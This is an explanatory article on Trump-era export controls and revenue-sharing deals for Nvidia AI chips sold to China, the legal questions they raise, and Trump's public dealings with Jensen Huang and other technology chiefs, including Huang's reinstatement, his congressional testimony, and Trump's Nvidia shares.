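Under the cap, Nvidia would have to ship some 333,000 H200s to American users before it could sell 167,000, worth about $5 billion, to China. That rules out the unlimited sales that most alarmed critics, but would still let China buy a lot of computing power. Oddly, a Chinese company can seek case-by-case review for a data centre in China, while its data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

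### Is it legal?

The Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Scissors told the Associated Press that the 15 percent deal had no precedent, "probably because export taxes are unconstitutional". The Supreme Court has enforced the ban strictly. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the exporter used. A percentage of chip revenue is open to the same objection because it also depends on the value of the goods.

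Defenders of the 15 percent share have two replies. The first is that Nvidia agreed to pay, so the money could be a term of a bargain rather than a tax. But Nvidia could not sell without a licence, and courts are wary when the government offers permission in return for something the Constitution forbids it to demand. The second reply, which seems stronger, is that a chip that goes directly from Taiwan to China may not count as "exported from any State".

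The 2018 export control act is a separate obstacle because it bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The administration could answer that a share of later revenue isn't a filing charge, but Trump weakened that argument by saying he wanted payment because he was "giving you a release".

The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15 percent deal. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. Critics can still argue that the tariff is an export tax in disguise. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says it covers chips "not intended for use in the United States", and the government requires those chips to enter the country. Sending them through America also gives up the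 best defence of the 15 percent deal, because an H200 that leaves an American port for China is plainly an export from a state.

Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue over the deal, but they wanted it. Either could seek a refund after paying, though it would be suing the government that decides its next licence. Customers or shareholders would have to show a direct injury of their own. Taxpayers generally cannot sue merely because they think the government is acting unlawfully, and members of Congress face similar limits. The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. An arrangement of doubtful legality could therefore last for years without a ruling.

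### What China bought

Chinese resistance was the larger obstacle to collecting any money. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's representatives to ask whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden ways to control a chip or read its data remotely. By August officials were telling companies not to use the H20, according to a Bloomberg report that Combs cited. Nvidia denied having any backdoors or kill switches, but some members of Congress wanted to require kill switches in certain chips, which was unlikely to ease Chinese concerns.

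The H200 did no better at first. When Trump announced the sales, Beijing had already told companies to avoid American technology, as LexisNexis' *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) noted. On the day Commerce published its new policy, a headline in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) cited David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that China was "rejecting" the chip. Despite Xi's positive response, Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China by late February.

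There appears to be no public figure for how much the Treasury has received under either the 15 percent or the 25 percent arrangement. The sums on $5 billion of sales show only the amounts Trump was bargaining over.

Beijing's resistance fits Khan and colleagues' prediction that the Chinese government would favour Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington did. But many Chinese companies still used Nvidia's chips by renting them abroad.

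### The November 2026 rule and Shenzhen

Trump's "no" on Blackwell had applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could still train its models on advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian or Thai data centre. On November 16, 2026, as Trump left for China to meet Xi, the administration moved to restrict this. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). That is unusual, since BIS normally writes export controls. Commerce was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described an administration divided over foreign chip sales.

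According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on the measure that the January rule uses for a single chip. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train large models. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several linked sites. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt.

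The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after Commerce promised to. The Korea Times reported that during that delay, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The new rule is in force, but it is an interim rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

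It took effect on November 19, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The talks did not visibly loosen the chip controls. Ten days later, a reporter at the White House asked Trump whether China should have Blackwell chips. "No, they shouldn't have. No, not to Blackwell," he said, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026).

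In the same exchange he said Nvidia had two new chips coming "fairly soon" that "will make Blackwell obsolete". In August 2025 he had also called the H20 "obsolete" to explain why China could have it. He was not announcing a sale of Blackwell, which he said was a chip "we want to protect". But if he considers obsolete chips fit to sell, his refusal to sell Blackwell may last only until Nvidia's next generation is widely available.

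## How has Trump dealt in public with Jensen Huang and other technology chiefs?

Trump tends to describe chip policy as something he and Jensen Huang settled between themselves. He said the two of them haggled over the 15 percent deal, and Huang later gave Congress a similar account of the H200 deal. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Trump opened at 50 percent, Huang countered with 15, and they settled on 25. Trump bargained just as personally with the heads of Apple and Intel, but he showed them less affection.

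### The $500 billion man

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Days later, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI equipment in the United States over four years with TSMC, Foxconn and other manufacturers. On April 30 Huang joined other executives at a White House event on investment, where he said Trump's encouragement had sped up American manufacturing.

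Two weeks later, Trump looked for Huang in the audience in Riyadh. He told him, "What a job you've done," and said that Huang was "putting in $500 billion", according to an American Presidency Project transcript. In Abu Dhabi, he said that Huang "is spending $500 billion", according to another of the project's transcripts.

The $500 billion in Nvidia's announcement, however, was the value of the equipment the factories would produce, most of which customers would pay for. To spend that much itself over four years, Nvidia would need $125 billion a year, nearly all of its revenue in the previous financial year (about $130 billion).

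Trump also said in Riyadh that Huang claimed to have 99 percent of the chip market, adding "I don't know". The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Google's own AI chips had a third as much combined computing power as Nvidia's in 2025. If so, Nvidia's share of AI computing power was at most 75 percent, and Trump was right to doubt the claim.

At an AI summit in Washington on July 23, 2025, Trump told a complimentary story about Nvidia's dominance with Huang present. He said that before he knew who Huang was, he had thought the government could "break them up a little bit" to create some competition. He dropped the idea after hearing that rivals would need about ten years to catch up, and then he got to know Huang. A president can't break up a company alone, since the government would have to win an antitrust lawsuit, and Trump didn't mention one.

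### Huang's arguments and what followed

Huang has argued in public for looser export controls throughout the term, often shortly before a decision.

| Huang's public position | What the administration did next |
|---|---|
| April 30, 2025: the diffusion rule should change because China is close behind | May 13: Commerce drops the rule |
| May 2025: controls on China have failed and spurred on Huawei | July: Washington says H20 sales can resume |
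| October 31, 2025: he hopes to sell Blackwell in China, but Trump will decide | November 2: Trump says no |
| December 3, 2025: China will not accept degraded chips | December 8: Trump allows the H200 and attacks "degraded" products |

The last row most strongly suggests Huang's influence, because Trump used the same word five days after Huang did. But the sequence doesn't establish that Huang caused any of these decisions. Other large technology companies also opposed the diffusion rule, and Lutnick tied the H20's return to rare earth magnets. Access to Trump didn't always help Huang, who reportedly attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in early April 2025, within days of the H20 restriction.

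In October 2025, Trump called off a planned deployment of federal forces to San Francisco and publicly credited Huang, one of the people who had phoned him about it, with changing his mind.

Huang told House investigators in December 2026 that Trump and Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said of Trump (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). Huang could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either man.

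### Cook, Tan and Musk

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive in 2025, had also promised to spend $500 billion in the United States. In Riyadh, Trump told Huang, "Tim Cook isn't here, but you are". In Doha on May 15, he complained that Apple was moving iPhone production to India and said he had told Cook, "I don't want you building in India". That evening in Abu Dhabi, he praised Apple's spending as "a really good example" of investment in America. A week later, he threatened a 25 percent tariff on iPhones made abroad.

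Cook visited the Oval Office in August and pledged another $100 billion, raising Apple's total to $600 billion over four years. He also gave Trump a glass plaque on a gold base. That day Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on imported chips and said that companies building in the United States, including Apple, would not have to pay it. Apple kept making iPhones in India. Its original $500 billion pledge included ordinary spending on suppliers, staff and television production, which made the total easier to reach. The exemption was worth less than Trump's announcement suggested, because the chip tariff that arrived in January 2026 was only 25 percent and covered few products.

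On August 7, 2025, Trump posted that Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive since March, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, had just questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Cotton had also asked about Cadence, a chip-design software firm Tan used to run, which had pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11 and kept his job.

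On August 22 Intel agreed to give the government 433.3 million shares, just under 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Trump said Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion". The government paid with money the Biden administration had already awarded Intel, mostly as grants to build American factories. Intel had expected to receive it without issuing shares. The deal didn't address the conflict of interest that Trump had called disqualifying two weeks earlier.

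The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Elon Musk had tried to hold up the Abu Dhabi campus deal because it included OpenAI, a rival of his company xAI. He reportedly warned G42 that Trump would not approve the deal unless xAI was part of it. Trump approved it anyway, although Musk was then a White House adviser and had been his largest campaign donor. OpenAI stayed in the deal, and the July 2026 rule made xAI an approved buyer alongside it. The dispute took place in private, so it shows little about how Trump deals with executives in public.

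The government's most solid gain came from Intel, which issued the shares. Apple's four-year promise has no published penalty for missing it, and the government's share of Nvidia's revenue depended on Chinese customers who mostly weren't buying.

### Huang's fall and return

On October 8, 2026, Trump presented Huang with the National Medal of Science. On November 12, Huang stepped down over a relationship with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence.

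Trump soon began calling for Huang's return and grew more insistent over the following days, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. On November 16, asked whether Nvidia should reinstate Huang, Trump said "I would not mind that". The next day Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to reinstate him. By Friday Trump wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", and on Sunday he urged the board directly to reinstate him. He also reportedly dialled into a board meeting. On Monday, November 23, the directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent.

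Trump told CNBC that day, "I convinced them. I made the deal," as ABC News reported in *'I made the deal'* (2026). White House communications director Steven Cheung said Trump was "totally involved".

Trump said the directors "did ask for assurance on the national security threat" before Huang returned as chief executive, and that the government gave it, according to the interview transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He added, "at least with everything we know". Nvidia was firmer in its statement, saying that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had left the board confident that Huang posed no security risk, but it named no officials and described no evidence.

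The assurance also protected the directors, whom shareholders might have sued if Huang's return had gone badly. A corporate governance expert quoted in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) thought Huang's return became inevitable once the board was no longer legally vulnerable.

It is harder to judge how reliable the assurance was. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Trump pressed ahead despite concerns from his own national security agencies. Trump said a "very thorough investigation" had "exonerated" Huang, and ABC News asked the White House which investigation he meant. Federal authorities were still examining Nvidia's business practices and the alleged Chinese intelligence operation when the board voted. On December 3 a Justice Department official said the department had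 no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That supports Trump on the criminal question, but it doesn't rule out a security risk, which need not involve a crime.

Trump's own argument was mostly about talent. He told CNBC that "losing the brain power of somebody like Jensen" would be a far bigger threat than anything in the allegations. When the interviewer raised the woman's reported contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, he answered, "Well, who isn't in contact?" He also said Xi considered Huang brilliant.

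In the same interview, Trump said nobody could copy Nvidia's best chips. He said he "used to hear 10 years" for their lead, though it might be two, three or four. Even the shorter lead would weaken Huang's case for selling to China, which rests on the danger that Chinese firms will soon build good substitutes. Trump called the H200 "semi-obsolete" and said there was "not even a big market for it".

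### What Huang told Congress

Huang answered questions under oath for more than 11 hours in a closed House session on December 1, 2026, and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the senators, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

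Huang said that Nvidia had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. He placed the problem further down the supply chain, where computer makers build Nvidia's chips into servers for data centres and cloud companies, which may rent them to someone else. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the final users, Huang replied, "They're not my customers."

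This answer matters because, under the November 2026 rule, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows about who will use its chips. Limited visibility of final users reduces what Nvidia knows, but export law treats deliberately ignoring warning signs as knowledge. Huang said Nvidia's new Fleet Intelligence system could help verify where chips are and who has them, but conceded that some customers and countries might refuse it.

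Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee were as hostile to Huang as Democrats were. Katie Britt of Alabama called his support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told him "I don't believe a single word that you say" and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also criticised the administration, asking "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

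White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton responded that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American developers and away from "Chinese shell companies". Trump defended Huang again on Fox News the day after the hearing, but conceded that Huang may have deserved the tough questions.

The White House also exchanged emails and phone calls with Huang's lawyers before he testified, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Lawyers Provided ‘Guidance’ to Huang’s Team* (2026). Such contact could be routine, since Huang was going to describe conversations with the president, but it looks worse when the committees are also investigating how the administration enforced its own rules.

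### The shares and the ballroom

Trump had a financial interest in Huang's return. The Washington Post estimated that he held between $13 million and $62 million in Nvidia stock by August 2026 (cited in The Dispute Index, *Trump Nvidia stock*, 2026). The range is wide because disclosure forms list values in bands. CNBC counted 103 Nvidia trades in his accounts, worth up to $97.5 million (cited in Stanciuc, *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*, 2026).

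If the holding was still that size on November 23, a 30 percent rise would have added roughly $4 million to $19 million to its value in a day. Its size on that date is uncertain because, as Shalev (2026) notes in *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board The National Security ‘Assurance' It Needed*, no filing covers the months after August.

Democrats call Trump's Nvidia shares a conflict of interest. The White House says independent managers run the portfolio, and the Trump Organization says the arrangement is meant to "avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest". The main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts presidents, so it did not require Trump to sell the shares. Outside managers can keep him from choosing trades, but he can still learn from his disclosures that he owns Nvidia stock, and his decisions affect its price.

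Nvidia also gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), drawing on Huang's testimony and reports by CBS, CNBC and the Washington Post, dates the gift to October 2025, about two months before Trump approved the H200. Huang testified that "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" and presented options based on what other donors had given. Nvidia's board chose the top tier. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang had described a request from Trump himself, but in the transcript Huang said Trump did not ask him personally.

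Huang told reporters in October 2025 that Nvidia was a donor, without giving the amount. The next month, the White House left Nvidia, which had asked for anonymity, off its list of 37 donors. Huang said there was "no relationship" between the gift and the chip decision, and an Nvidia spokesperson called the company's support for the country "independent of any business interests". A spokesperson for Trump said he "can't be bought".

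No public evidence shows that Nvidia's $25 million gift secured the H200 decision. Apple gave at the same level, and the sum was roughly an hour's revenue for Nvidia at the time. The small amount is weak evidence against a link, though, because it also made the request easy to grant. The White House was asking for money from a company whose access to China depended on the president, and Huang told Congress it "didn't occur to me to say that it wasn't appropriate".
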